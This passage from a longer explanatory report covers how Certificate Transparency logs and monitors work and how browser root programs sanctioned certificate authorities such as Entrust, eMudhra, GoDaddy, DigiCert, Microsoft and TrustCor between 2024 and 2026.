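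Compulsory logging contributed little to the eventual discovery. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina, so their rules gave it no reason to log anything. Windows did trust it, and most of the programs that make encrypted DNS queries to 1.1.1.1 don't check SCTs. Fina said the certificates had appeared in the logs because of its error, and Cloudflare replied that Fina had been right to publish them. If Fina had not logged the certificates, they would have worked just as well against those programs, and probably nobody outside the company would know about them. Cloudflare called the detection lucky and urged every root program to make logging compulsory.

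No attack seems to have followed. Fina said it had kept the private keys in its own systems and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 across the wider internet, though it could not have detected an interception close to the user.

### Whether monitors find everything

Few domain owners can read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues examined 88 public logs in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) and calculated that a monitor covering only the necessary ones would have had to process about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, every day. The volume has grown since then.

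Li and colleagues also tested how complete the results from five third-party monitoring services were. They chose 6,000 websites from a list of the million most popular, collected just over three million certificates for them, and compared the services' results. None of the services could be relied on to return every certificate for a domain, and for some domains even their combined results were probably incomplete. A false certificate could therefore be recorded in a properly working log without the domain's owner finding it.

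In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues proposed checking the monitors against each other, using a program that sent the same queries to several services and looked for differences. In a 52-day trial with six monitors, about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates, it found 14 likely faults in the services' design or software. This method misses any certificate that all the monitors overlook, but it can expose a fault like Cloudflare's failure to handle IP addresses if another service handles them properly.

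The studies measure whether a monitor finds a certificate, but domain owners must also read the warning. Yang and Nakarikanti write in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare's service covers more than 650,000 customer domains. It used to email customers about every new certificate, including those Cloudflare had ordered for them. One customer switched the service off everywhere because he no longer read the messages.

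Cloudflare's solution is to recognize the certificates it ordered by their public keys. It creates a new key pair for each certificate and now stores a hash of the public key before sending the order to the CA. The monitor computes the same hash from each log entry it finds and emails the customer only if the hash is not on file. An attacker who obtains a certificate elsewhere will have a different key, so the alert still goes out. However, an intruder who orders a certificate through the customer's own Cloudflare account would presumably cause no alert.

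Cloudflare's service is free, but customers have to turn it on. It also doesn't flag look-alike names such as cloudf1are.com, so it won't warn a bank when a fraudster registers a similar address.

### What the logs give away

Logs publish the names of internal servers as well as public sites. Apple acknowledges that some organisations can't use logging because they can't reveal that these servers exist. It lets administrators relax the logging requirement for chosen domains on devices they manage. An organisation can also run a private CA that only its own devices trust, or get a certificate for *.example.com, which covers every name one level below the domain without listing them.

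Attackers read the logs to find new servers. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues set up decoy sites whose names they had revealed only through logged certificates, and strangers began probing them within minutes. A new server may still have default passwords or unfinished software, so its owner should secure it before requesting a certificate. Hiding a server's name was never strong protection, and losing that protection seems to matter less than exposing false certificates, but the people who lose it are often not the ones who benefit. Logging can expose a small organisation's unfinished server even if nobody ever issues a false certificate for its domain.

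### Merkle Tree Certificates

Logging is an addition to an older system, and a certificate still carries one set of signatures from CAs and another from logs. This will become expensive when browsers move to signatures that can withstand quantum computers. A typical connection today includes five signatures: two in the chain of certificates, two in the SCTs, and one that the server makes to prove it holds its private key. It also includes two public keys. With current methods, all this takes up roughly 450 bytes. ML-DSA-44, a standard quantum-resistant method, has signatures of 2,420 bytes and keys of 1,312 bytes, so the total would be

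5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes.

Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by making the log part of the certificate. The CA keeps a public, append-only tree of everything it issues. It adds a batch of new entries and signs the tree head once for the whole batch, and other organisations check the tree and countersign. The browser downloads recent tree heads in the background. When the user visits a site, the server sends an inclusion proof that connects its entry to a head the browser already has. If a batch contains four million entries, the proof needs 22 hashes of 32 bytes, or 704 bytes. The connection then carries one signature, one key and the proof:

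2,420 + 1,312 + 704 = 4,436 bytes.

A browser without a recent tree head needs a longer version of the certificate that includes the signatures on the head. This version lets a site start using a new certificate before browsers have received the latest heads, which avoids the delay that CAs objected to in 2013.

In either version, a certificate that isn't in the tree can't work, because the inclusion proof is part of what makes it valid. Google originally wanted this property but settled for SCTs. The countersigners do much the same job as witnesses, so a split view would require enough of them to collude or fail. But an attacker who tricks a CA, as in the September hijacks, would get a Merkle Tree Certificate as easily as an ordinary one, and somebody would still have to notice the entry.

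Google and Cloudflare have tested Merkle Tree Certificates on live connections, with ordinary certificates as a backup. Google has no immediate plan to add traditional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures to Chrome's root store, according to The Hacker News' *Google Develops Merkle Tree Certificates to Enable Quantum-Resistant HTTPS in Chrome* (2026). Instead, it intends to accept Merkle Tree Certificates through a separate Chrome Quantum-resistant Root Program. SecurityWeek reports that this program will run alongside the existing one and that, in its third phase, sites will be able to opt in to protection against downgrades. Without that protection, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-style certificate for a site that had already switched to the new kind. In its October 2026 statement on the hijacks, Google still listed the program among its long-term improvements,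 and the web still relied on ordinary certificates with SCTs.

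## 2024 to 2026: how certificate authorities are punished now

Google and Mozilla largely improvised their response to Symantec and spent months arguing with the company and each other over dates and remedies. Root programs now follow a more settled procedure, which starts with a public admission by the CA and can end with the removal of its root.

### From incident report to removal

A CA that breaks a rule has to file an incident report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. The guidelines for these reports come from the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several root programs share. According to CCADB (2023), the reports should contain lessons that help other CAs avoid the same fault. A typical report gives the number of certificates affected, a timeline, the cause, and a list of repairs with due dates. It also has sections on what went well and where the CA got lucky.

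Anyone can then ask questions, including root program staff, competing CAs and volunteers, and the CA has a week to answer. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* (2024), questioners noticed that the company had promised only one repair, due on 19 January 2038. DigiCert apologised and changed the date to December 2024. One volunteer complained that much of the real debate happens at industry meetings, which people without a corporate sponsor can't easily attend.

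Meanwhile, the CA must revoke the certificates. The Baseline Requirements allow 24 hours if someone has exposed the private key or if the domain check was unreliable. They allow five days for most other breaches, including certificates that contradict the CA's own published policy. A CA that misses the deadline has to file a second report about the delay. GoDaddy had already reported its faulty certificates when it filed a delay report, *GoDaddy*, on Mozilla Bugzilla in October 2026.

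Root programs do not automatically distrust a CA for revoking certificates late. Google told DigiCert in 2024 that a delay alone was no cause for action and that it would consider the wider context. If a root program loses confidence in a CA, it usually sets a date and rejects any certificate logged after that date. It can remove the root once the older certificates have expired. In an emergency, it blocks certificates at once.

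### Why the cut-off uses the log's timestamp

A cut-off based on a certificate's start date would be easy to evade, because a dishonest CA can backdate certificates, as WoSign and StartCom did. Chrome instead uses the timestamps in the certificate's SCTs, which come from logs. It verifies the SCTs and rejects the certificate if the earliest timestamp is later than the cut-off for that root.

To get around this check, a CA needs a log operator willing to sign a false timestamp. It can't collect SCTs before the deadline and sell them to new customers afterwards, because each SCT covers the domain name and public key in the certificate. One false timestamp would be enough, since Chrome uses the earliest one. But Chrome also requires an SCT from a second operator, and an honest second log would record the true time, so anyone who compared the two timestamps would see the gap.

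In 2022, Mozilla set a cut-off for TrustCor, a CA that researchers had linked to a spyware company. Firefox did not check SCTs until 2025, so Mozilla had to rely on the start dates that TrustCor wrote in its own certificates.

A cut-off is much easier on site owners than Symantec's removal was, because their existing certificates keep working until they expire, and owners only have to choose another CA at the next renewal. But this is acceptable only if the existing certificates are probably sound, as was the case with the three CAs that Google distrusted in 2024 and 2025.

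### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Entrust, an American company, sold certificates mainly to banks, governments and other large organisations. In March 2024 it disclosed that more than 26,000 of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The certificates named the right owners, and Entrust considered the omission harmless. It kept issuing them for a while and missed the five-day deadline for revoking them.

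After similar delays in revoking certificates in 2020, Entrust had promised Mozilla that it would revoke on time in future. In May 2024, Mozilla listed a series of recent incidents and asked the company to account for them. Entrust's reply did not satisfy the root programs. On 27 June, Google cited a pattern of concerning behaviour over several years and announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates logged after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Mozilla set its own cut-off at the end of November.

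Customers therefore had more than four months' notice. Google also told them they could postpone the change by renewing with Entrust just before the cut-off, though they would eventually have to move. Entrust arranged to resell certificates issued by another CA, SSL.com, and in January 2025 sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

Google gave less notice to Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. It announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would reject any of their certificates logged after 31 July. Google cited compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. Chunghwa said it would work to regain Chrome's trust. Both firms had other business to rely on, Chunghwa in telecoms and Netlock in electronic signatures.

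Google made its case against these three companies without claiming that anyone had attacked users with their certificates. It argued that a CA that repeatedly fails to repair small faults will probably handle a serious one badly. That seems a reasonable inference, and it lets a root program act before users are harmed. But a "pattern" has no fixed threshold, so a CA can't know in advance how many late revocations it can have before it loses its place. The public reports make the judgement easier to check, because anyone can compare what a CA promised with what it later did.

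### eMudhra's one-byte keys

eMudhra is a company in Bengaluru and the largest seller of digital signature certificates in India, with about 38% of that market by value, according to The Indian Express' *Why Google, Mozilla, other browsers blocked eMudhra certificates over security lapse*. It sold website certificates under the name emSign. They brought in only about 1% of its revenue, yet all four major root programs accepted them for any site in the world.

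On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, the formal procedure by which a CA creates its keys. Staff generated 16 keys for intermediates in Utimaco hardware modules and planned to move them to modules from another manufacturer, Crypto4A, for a delayed site in the United States. To connect the two products, they wrote their own script and switched off the Utimaco module's approved security mode during the transfer. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that one line of this script cut the private keys for eight intermediates to their first byte. Staff then requested certificates for the damaged keys.

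These were elliptic-curve keys, for which the private key is simply a number, d. The public key is

Q = d × G,

where G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses, and d × G means adding G to itself d times under the curve's rules. Computing Q from d is easy. Going from Q back to d is impractical if d is large and random. eMudhra's keys should have been random numbers of 384 bits, which allows about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. A single byte allows 256, and zero is not a valid key, so an attacker has to try at most 255 values.

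Scott Helme, a security researcher, recovered all eight private keys from the public certificates in less than a second on his laptop. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) lists them as 156, 230, 115, 56, 155, 4, 66 and 237. To find the sixth, he only had to compute G, 2 × G, 3 × G and 4 × G, and the last of these matched the public key in the certificate.

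Six of the intermediates were for websites and two for signing software. Anyone who worked out the private key of one of the six could have issued certificates for any domain. The certificates looked normal because 4 × G is a valid point on the curve. eMudhra passed two audits under WebTrust, the standard auditing scheme for CAs, while the certificates were public. eMudhra admitted that the ceremony hadn't tested the strength of the keys or compared them with the originals, but pointed out that the Baseline Requirements don't demand such a check.

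A sign of the problem may have appeared within weeks. Sectigo had also signed certificates for the eight keys in May 2025, which gave them a second route to a trusted root. On 3 June it warned eMudhra that the signatures on the revocation lists of six intermediates failed verification. eMudhra's email system quarantined the warning, so Sectigo reported the failures publicly two days later (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). eMudhra explained that it had signed the lists with the wrong keys, according to another report in Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). A device that still held the original keys would produce this kind of error, because its signatures would not match the damaged keys in the certificates. The link is unconfirmed, but if the cause was the same, eMudhra and everyone reading the tracker missed a chance to find it 16 months earlier.

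On Saturday 17 October 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne told eMudhra and the root programs about the keys. As proof, he signed the message "We have a problem here" with all eight. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* reports that Mozilla learned of the leak at 20:06 UTC. Mozilla recovered the keys itself, and its block reached Firefox in under three hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*. Chrome blocked the intermediates the same evening, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla also removed the root that had signed them, and Google scheduled the same change in Chrome for 27 October.

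The root programs could act this quickly against eMudhra because they didn't have to interpret the evidence, whereas with Entrust they had to judge years of explanations. Any engineer could confirm eMudhra's fault immediately, and no promise from the company could make the keys secret again.

### What eMudhra said and did

eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates within 14 hours and apologised. "The flaw was ours," it said, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. It found no breach of its systems and no sign that anyone had misused the keys. Singh, in *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*, adds that the company had put only one of the intermediates into production and that none had issued certificates to customers.

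eMudhra's shares fell by 40% in two days, according to Business Standard's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security flaws* (2026). On 22 October, the company announced it would leave the website certificate business. It complained that the public scrutiny was out of proportion to a business that brought in 1% of its revenue. Biometric Update's *eMudhra exits SSL/TLS certificate business following cryptographic failure* reports that the company also blamed rising compliance costs and competition from free certificates, and offered customers free replacement certificates from partners.

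The revenue figure helps explain why the company left so readily, though it is a poor measure of the danger to users. A business that earns 1% of its owner's revenue gives the owner little reason to pay for a long recovery, and perhaps had given it little reason to invest in careful key ceremonies.

eMudhra first said that the ceremony's other keys, which used the older RSA method, were safe. It later found that their secret parts had been in the ceremony computer's ordinary memory during the transfer, outside the protection of the hardware modules. By mid-November it had withdrawn the assurance and revoked another eight intermediates. In 2011, an early claim that the damage was limited was also withdrawn after investigation, in the case of the Dutch government's certificates.

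The root programs then handled eMudhra's roots differently. Google and Mozilla decided to let certificates from eMudhra's older root expire. Apple was due to end its trust on 30 November, according to eMudhra, while Microsoft planned to remove all ten remaining roots from 16 November. A site owner who wanted to reach users of every root program therefore had to replace any affected certificate before Microsoft's date.

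### Software that ignores logs and block lists

No website certificate from the eight intermediates had appeared in the logs, so browsers that require SCTs were almost certainly safe even before they blocked the keys.

Much other software has no such protection. Helme names curl, which downloads files from the command line, and Python, Java, Git and other programming tools. By default, they trust a list of roots stored on the computer and check neither SCTs nor revocation, so eMudhra's and Sectigo's revocations had no effect on these tools. Helme's most alarming example is an installation script that fetches a program over HTTPS and runs it without checking a signature. An attacker with a forged certificate and control of the connection could substitute any program, and the victim's computer would run it.

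These programs needed updates of their own. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site set up to explain the incident, listed patches for more than a dozen systems and tools, some still pending at the time. Removing eMudhra's root was not enough, because the route through Sectigo remained. The makers of the Go programming language changed its certificate check to reject the eight intermediates by either route, but developers had to rebuild every program that contained the old check. On Apple computers, Safari was blocking the certificates in October, but curl and Git kept accepting them until a later system update.

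Nobody can say whether an attacker used the keys against such software between April 2025 and October 2026. An attack on a program that does not check logs leaves no entry in them, and working out the keys required no break-in that someone might have noticed. India's computer emergency team said that, as of 21 October, no public disclosure had confirmed malicious use.

The same software also weakens the milder penalty, because a program that doesn't read SCTs has no independent timestamp to compare with a cut-off date and so can't apply one as Chrome does. Whoever maintains the program's list of roots has to choose between keeping a distrusted CA and removing it, which makes the program reject all the CA's existing certificates.

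### GoDaddy's 403,643 certificates

On the weekend when Wayne reported eMudhra's keys, GoDaddy was trying to revoke more than 400,000 certificates whose keys were not at fault. An outsider had noticed that details in the certificates did not match GoDaddy's published policy. Antipov (2026) explains in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* that the errors concerned policy identifiers and links to the documents describing how GoDaddy issues certificates. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the published certificate profiles and resumed. From 14 October it contacted customers, including government agencies, banks and medical organisations.

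GoDaddy first counted 404,607 faulty certificates, the figure reported in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* (Ahmed, 2026), and later corrected this to 403,643. It had revoked 170,566 of them, or 42%, by the 18 October deadline. By 22 October it had revoked 378,067, and the other 25,576 had expired.

Some of the sites belonged to the government of Gibraltar. Gibraltar Broadcasting Corporation's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that they might be unreachable or show security warnings while staff installed replacement certificates. The government told people not to bypass the warnings or enter personal or payment details on those pages. The advice was correct, since a user can't distinguish a paperwork error from an attack, but it left some public services unavailable online because of a wrong link in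 a certificate.

GoDaddy's haste is easier to understand given what happened to Entrust, whose troubles also began with a faulty link to a policy document. Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2021) records that GoDaddy itself had failed to revoke about 310,000 certificates on time in November 2021, after somebody exposed their private keys. That failure put users in danger, unlike the fault in 2026.

### DigiCert's missing underscore and the court order

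In July 2024, a month after Google's decision on Entrust, DigiCert discovered a fault in one of its domain checks, which asks the customer to create a DNS record with a random value in its name. The value had to begin with an underscore, but DigiCert had omitted the underscore for some customers. Without it, on a service that lets strangers choose their own names under a shared domain, a stranger might be able to register the required name and pass the check for the whole domain. There was no sign that anyone had done so, but a fault in a domain check means the affected certificates must be revoked within 24 hours.

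On the evening of 29 July, DigiCert told customers that it would revoke their certificates within a day. Some thought the email was a phishing attempt, and others didn't see it in time. The next day a customer, Alegeus Technologies, asked a court in Utah to stop the revocation. The court granted a temporary order less than four hours before the deadline.

The order came from one customer, but DigiCert extended the deadline to five days for everyone. DigiCert (2024) said that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates without interrupting essential services. It then tried to identify which customers had truly exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed to that it gave up and let everyone use the full extension. It finished revoking all 83,267 certificates on 3 August.

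Google's staff said that they had no authority to waive the Baseline Requirements and that DigiCert had to weigh the risks itself, though they accepted that customers had faced difficulties. One commenter on the tracker asked why DigiCert had not done more to contest the order, since its standard agreement allowed it to revoke certificates without notice if industry standards required it. DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had accepted such terms, but declined on legal advice to discuss the case beyond the public filings. Another commenter suggested that CAs should revoke first and notify customers afterwards, which would leave no time for a lawsuit but would take down every affected site without warning.

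A root program can punish a CA for obeying a court order, but it can't overturn the order. The dispute ended within days, so it's still unclear what root programs would do if a large CA faced a long injunction.

### Microsoft's 75 million certificates

Microsoft, which runs a CA as well as a root program, made the largest documentation error of this kind. While reformatting its policy document in July 2024, it added a statement that its certificates lacked a technical field called keyEncipherment, which they had always contained. The error stayed in the document for nine months. Microsoft reported in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* that 75,361,465 affected certificates were still valid.

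The rules gave Microsoft five days to revoke all the certificates, but it did not meet that deadline. It said that doing so would have made its revocation lists larger than 600 megabytes, too large for many programs to download or process, and that sites with sound certificates would have failed as a result. It chose to revoke the certificates in batches from 28 May to 15 November 2025, while it rebuilt its system to spread revocations over many smaller lists. It estimated that over 90% of the certificates were no longer in use.

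By late August, Microsoft had revoked about 7.6 million certificates, and nearly 37 million had expired without being revoked. One commenter saw no point in revoking certificates that were about to expire, and thought Microsoft should concentrate on the ones in use. Another asked whether the company expected to remain a trusted CA, since Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event. Mozilla's representative praised Microsoft's progress towards shorter certificate lifetimes.

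Microsoft's technical excuse was sound, but only a very large CA could make it. Microsoft had known about the risk of oversized revocation lists before the incident. If such lists justify a six-month delay, a CA gets more time to comply because it has issued more certificates than it can safely revoke.

### Are the rules too strict?

Critics of mass revocation argue that it is certain to cause harm and prevents none. One person commenting on Microsoft's report compared it to recalling washing machines over a typing error in the manual. Revoking certificates for such errors also leads to more warning pages, which people may learn to ignore, as Google feared with Symantec. It could also encourage CAs to write vague policies, since a less detailed policy leaves fewer chances of a mismatch. In April 2026, SSL.com had to revoke certificates en masse because a supplier's component had performed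 its remote domain checks incorrectly. Its *Compliance Update* (2026) says that the checks had succeeded and that there was no security problem.

The first argument for strict deadlines is that it is dangerous to let CAs decide which of their own mistakes are harmless. Symantec made that judgement about its partners' certificates, and Entrust made it about the links missing from its certificates. Exceptions also tend to favour customers with lawyers and influence. An organisation that can't replace a certificate within five days because of a typing error won't be able to replace one within 24 hours when its key is stolen. DigiCert found that most of the affected customers still replaced certificates by hand.

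The last argument supports practising replacement more than it supports breaking real websites. Mozilla already requires CAs to rehearse this. Let's Encrypt (2026) described its yearly drill, in which it invents a fault, works out which certificates would be affected, tells customers' software to renew them and revokes certificates only in a test system. On DigiCert's report, a Google employee suggested another remedy. A CA that checked each domain by several methods might not need to revoke a certificate when one method turned out to be faulty.

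A longer revocation deadline for purely documentary errors would probably do users very little harm, provided that the root programs, rather than the CA, defined those errors in advance. The 24-hour rule still seems right for exposed keys and unreliable domain checks, despite the disruption. Events in October 2026 also showed an odd gap in the rules' priorities. GoDaddy had to revoke hundreds of thousands of certificates over policy details, but eMudhra was not required to check that its private keys were longer than one byte.

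### How shorter lifetimes make exclusion cheaper

In Microsoft's case, nearly five times as many certificates had expired as had been revoked by late August. Expiry also makes it easier to remove a CA. Until March 2026, a certificate could last 398 days. The maximum is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes*.

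Suppose a CA issues certificates at a steady rate, all with a lifetime of L days, and site owners keep each one until it expires. A browser then sets a cut-off date. After t days, the share of the CA's sites still using their old certificates is

1 − t/L.

After 30 days, 92% of the old certificates are still valid if their lifetime is 398 days, 85% if it is 200 days, and 36% if it is 47 days. With a 47-day lifetime, the last old certificate expires after 47 days instead of more than a year, so the root program can remove the root much sooner. It could also wait for most certificates to expire before rejecting the rest, which would have avoided much of the difficulty with Symantec.

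Shorter lifetimes also push site owners to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt will reduce its default certificate lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). Software that supports ACME Renewal Information (ARI) gets its renewal time from the CA. After a mistake, the CA can change that time to immediately, and the site replaces its certificate before the revocation. If the software can also use a different CA, a site owner may be able to leave a distrusted one with little more than a change of settings.

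Owners who renew by hand will find the change harder. In a 2025 survey by CyberArk, which sells certificate management software, 72% of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, according to TechTarget. A short lifetime also doesn't help a device that accepts only one CA's roots.

Short certificate lifetimes also make everyone more dependent on a CA being available. Let's Encrypt advises renewing after about two thirds of a certificate's lifetime, which leaves about 16 days to spare on a 47-day certificate. Antipov notes that a fault stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for several hours in May 2026. That caused no great problem, but an outage or a court order lasting three weeks would start to take sites offline. Short lifetimes make a large CA easier to exclude only if the remaining CAs can take on its customers in time.

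### Seven cases compared

In the cases below, the root programs acted fastest when somebody had exposed a key or obtained false certificates, and took months when they had to judge a CA's conduct. A CA's size mattered most in Symantec's case. The intervals have different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| CA | Size | Ground | Time to sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
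| DigiNotar, 2011 | Small, mainly Dutch | Hid a break-in that produced at least 531 false certificates | One day from the first public report to Mozilla's announcement | Bankrupt within a month |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Smaller than Symantec | Backdated certificates and deceived root programs | Mozilla acted in October 2016, Chrome in March 2017 | Browsers rejected new certificates first; StartCom prepared to reapply |
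| Symantec, 2017 | More than 30% of valid certificates in 2015 | Years of poor checks and poor supervision of partners | 21 months from Ayer's message to Chrome's final step | Sold the business to DigiCert for nearly $1 billion and a 30% share |
| Entrust, 2024 | Medium, with many large customers | Late revocations and unkept promises | About eight months from the March disclosure to Chrome's cut-off | Resold SSL.com's certificates, then sold the business to Sectigo |
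| Chunghwa Telecom, 2025 | Small worldwide, important in Taiwan | Compliance failures and unkept promises | Two months from announcement to cut-off | Chrome rejected new certificates; the company sought to regain trust |
| Netlock, 2025 | Small, mainly Hungarian | Compliance failures and unkept promises | Two months from announcement to cut-off | Chrome rejected new certificates |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Small in website certificates, large in Indian digital signatures | Eight intermediates with one-byte private keys | Hours from report to block; ten days to the planned removal of the root from Chrome | Left the website certificate business |

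## 2015 to 2026: who decides which authorities are trusted

A CA that sells certificates for public websites needs the approval of Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, because few site owners will pay for a certificate that fails for some of their visitors. Each company decides separately, and a single refusal by the maker of a widely used browser can take away most of a CA's business. Microsoft trusted Fina CA but the other three did not. Fina could still issue certificates for programs on Windows, but an ordinary website would have had little use for them.

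### Four lists and their copies

Google's decision matters most. In 2025, Chrome accounted for roughly two thirds of web use worldwide, Safari about a sixth, Edge around 5% and Firefox between 2% and 3%, according to StatCounter. Chrome on iPhones uses Apple's root store, so these shares slightly overstate Google's reach and understate Apple's.

They understate Mozilla's reach much more. Debian, Ubuntu and other versions of Linux build their default lists of roots from Mozilla's, as do curl and a widely used Python library. Mozilla therefore decides which authorities a great many servers and scripts trust by default, even though their owners may never open Firefox.

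The copies can lose information. In 2022 Mozilla set a cut-off date for TrustCor, a small CA, and the chat log Ubuntu (2022) records developers trying to work out what the date meant. One had thought it applied to certificates signed after that day, then doubted it. Another comment was that such a date makes sense only if the CA itself can be trusted. This objection is fair because TrustCor itself wrote the dates that Firefox relied on.

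### How the CA/Browser Forum votes

Formally, CAs and browser makers share power in the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the Baseline Requirements. The Forum's *Bylaws* divide voting members into certificate issuers and "certificate consumers", who are mainly browser makers. To pass, a proposal needs at least two thirds of the issuers' votes and at least half plus one of the consumers' votes. Abstentions don't count, and at least one member of each group must vote yes. The vote is valid only if more than half of the usual number of active members took part.

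If 24 issuers and four browser makers vote, a proposal needs

24 × 2/3 = 16

votes from the issuers and

4 × 1/2 + 1 = 3

from the browser makers. Nine CAs can block it, and so can two browser makers. When fewer browser makers vote, each has more power. Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC095v3*, announced that a routine ballot had passed with 24 issuers and two consumers in favour. The two were Apple and Mozilla, and a no from either would have sunk it.

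Browser makers can also defeat a proposal by staying silent. According to episode 451 of *Root Causes*, a podcast produced by the CA Sectigo, a ballot on domain checks failed in 2024 because no certificate consumer voted yes, although several CAs did. Its supporters took it back to the working group to rewrite it.

CAs have less success when they oppose a change. They blocked a proposal to limit certificates to about one year, and Apple then imposed the limit on its own, according to Sectigo's *Root Causes 486*. Every CA that wanted its certificates to work in Safari had to comply. In July 2020 the Forum adopted a ballot called "Browser Alignment", and its rules now list a maximum of 398 days from September of that year. When Apple proposed 47 days, nobody voted against it, according to Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum Passes Ballot to Reduce SSL/TLS Certificates* (2025). Some CAs surely agreed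 with the change, and Sectigo, which endorsed it, sells software for automatic renewal. But any CA that disagreed had already seen Apple impose a limit that CAs had blocked.

Apple could do this because the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others" under its bylaws, so a root program is free to add its own requirements. The Czech academic network CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* calls the Forum "primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft, and Mozilla". The history of certificate lifetimes mostly supports that description, although the voting rules don't.

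Browser makers still take part in the Forum because it helps get their rules followed. It gives CAs one set of rules instead of four, and it lets the people who run issuing systems point out what won't work.

### Fast decisions and no appeal

The main advantage of leaving exclusion to root programs is speed. Mozilla's block on eMudhra's one-byte keys reached Firefox in under three hours. A court could hardly have heard both sides in that time. When a Utah court intervened in time for one of DigiCert's customers, the delay applied to all the others too.

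Root programs also do much of their reasoning in public, on Mozilla's bug tracker and mailing list. A certificate authority's competitors and a handful of volunteers can take part in an investigation from start to finish, which few government regulators allow. But root programs don't have to explain a decision to anyone who dislikes it.

Users can switch browsers, but this makes browser makers only weakly accountable to them. A browser maker loses users if it breaks too many sites, and it would suffer if criminals regularly emptied its users' bank accounts. But hardly anyone chooses a browser for its root store, and most people keep the one that came with their phone. Pressure from users probably makes browser makers avoid disasters, but they can't learn from it whether they treated a particular CA fairly.

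A CA that thinks it was treated unfairly has no independent body to appeal to. It can sue, but its customers will have left long before a judgment. All four root programs belong to American organisations, which discuss cases in English and are subject to American law. A Taiwanese or Hungarian CA may be essential in its own country, but its government has no say in whether the programs trust it.

In an emergency, the need to act within hours seems to outweigh these objections. They are stronger in a case like Entrust's, where Google gave four months' notice and relied on a pattern of conduct over several years. An outside panel could have reviewed that decision before the cut-off without putting users at extra risk.

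### When the browser maker is also a CA

Google runs a browser, a root program, several certificate logs and a CA called Google Trust Services, which issues certificates for Google's own sites and for other people's. It therefore judges both its own CA and its competitors. It could overlook its own CA's mistakes, or write rules that favor companies with free certificates and automatic renewal over companies that sell certificates by the year.

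There is little public evidence that it has done so. When Chrome dropped Symantec, it spared a few independently run intermediates, and Google and Apple were probably the only companies to benefit. Google Trust Services files its incident reports on Mozilla's tracker, as other CAs do, including one in 2021 about its failure to give timely updates on earlier incidents. It stayed in the root stores, but so did many other CAs with similar incidents. It has not had a public failure like Symantec's, so nobody has seen how Google would respond to one.

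Microsoft has come closer to such a test. It missed the deadline for tens of millions of certificates in 2025 and remained a trusted CA. Microsoft's own root program could not judge that impartially. The other three root programs could have acted, and may have held back because the error was harmless, because Microsoft is large, or both.

The other root programs are the main safeguard against favouritism by any one of them. If Google excused a serious failure by its own CA, Mozilla or Apple could still reject the CA's certificates. Doing so would hurt Mozilla, because Google's search engine and YouTube would stop working in Firefox but not in Chrome. Google also pays Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine, and those payments make up most of Mozilla's revenue.

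The Forum handles the conflict more neatly. Its bylaws require an organisation that qualifies as both issuer and consumer to pick one side, and they bar affiliates of a voting member from voting, so Google can't use its CA to vote twice. But this matters little if a browser maker can impose a rule regardless of the vote.

### TrustCor: exclusion without a false certificate

In 2022, researchers linked the certificate authority (CA) TrustCor to Measurement Systems, a company that distributed spyware in Android apps. TrustCor also ran an encrypted email service called MsgSafe. The University of Calgary (2022) reports that a test version of the MsgSafe app contained an early version of the spyware, and that the email service was operationally tied to the CA.

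Other details made TrustCor look odd. IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) reports the Washington Post's finding that its postal address was a mail drop in a Toronto shop. Its website listed one leader who had died months earlier and another who, according to his LinkedIn page, had left in 2019. None of this broke a rule about issuing certificates, and nobody found a certificate that TrustCor had wrongly issued.

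Mozilla put its questions to TrustCor on a public mailing list on 8 November and gave it until 22 November to answer. Mozilla (2022) said in that thread that if doubts remained, Firefox would reject new TrustCor certificates but keep accepting older ones while the inquiry continued. A TrustCor executive, Rachel McPherson, replied on the list. Mozilla allowed another eight days for discussion and announced its decision on 30 November.

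According to TechSpot's *Mozilla, Microsoft distrust TrustCor certificates*, the exchange established that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had been connected until at least 2021, and that a developer hired by TrustCor had had access to the spyware's readable source code. Mozilla thought TrustCor had not answered its most pressing questions. McPherson said TrustCor was "incredibly disappointed".

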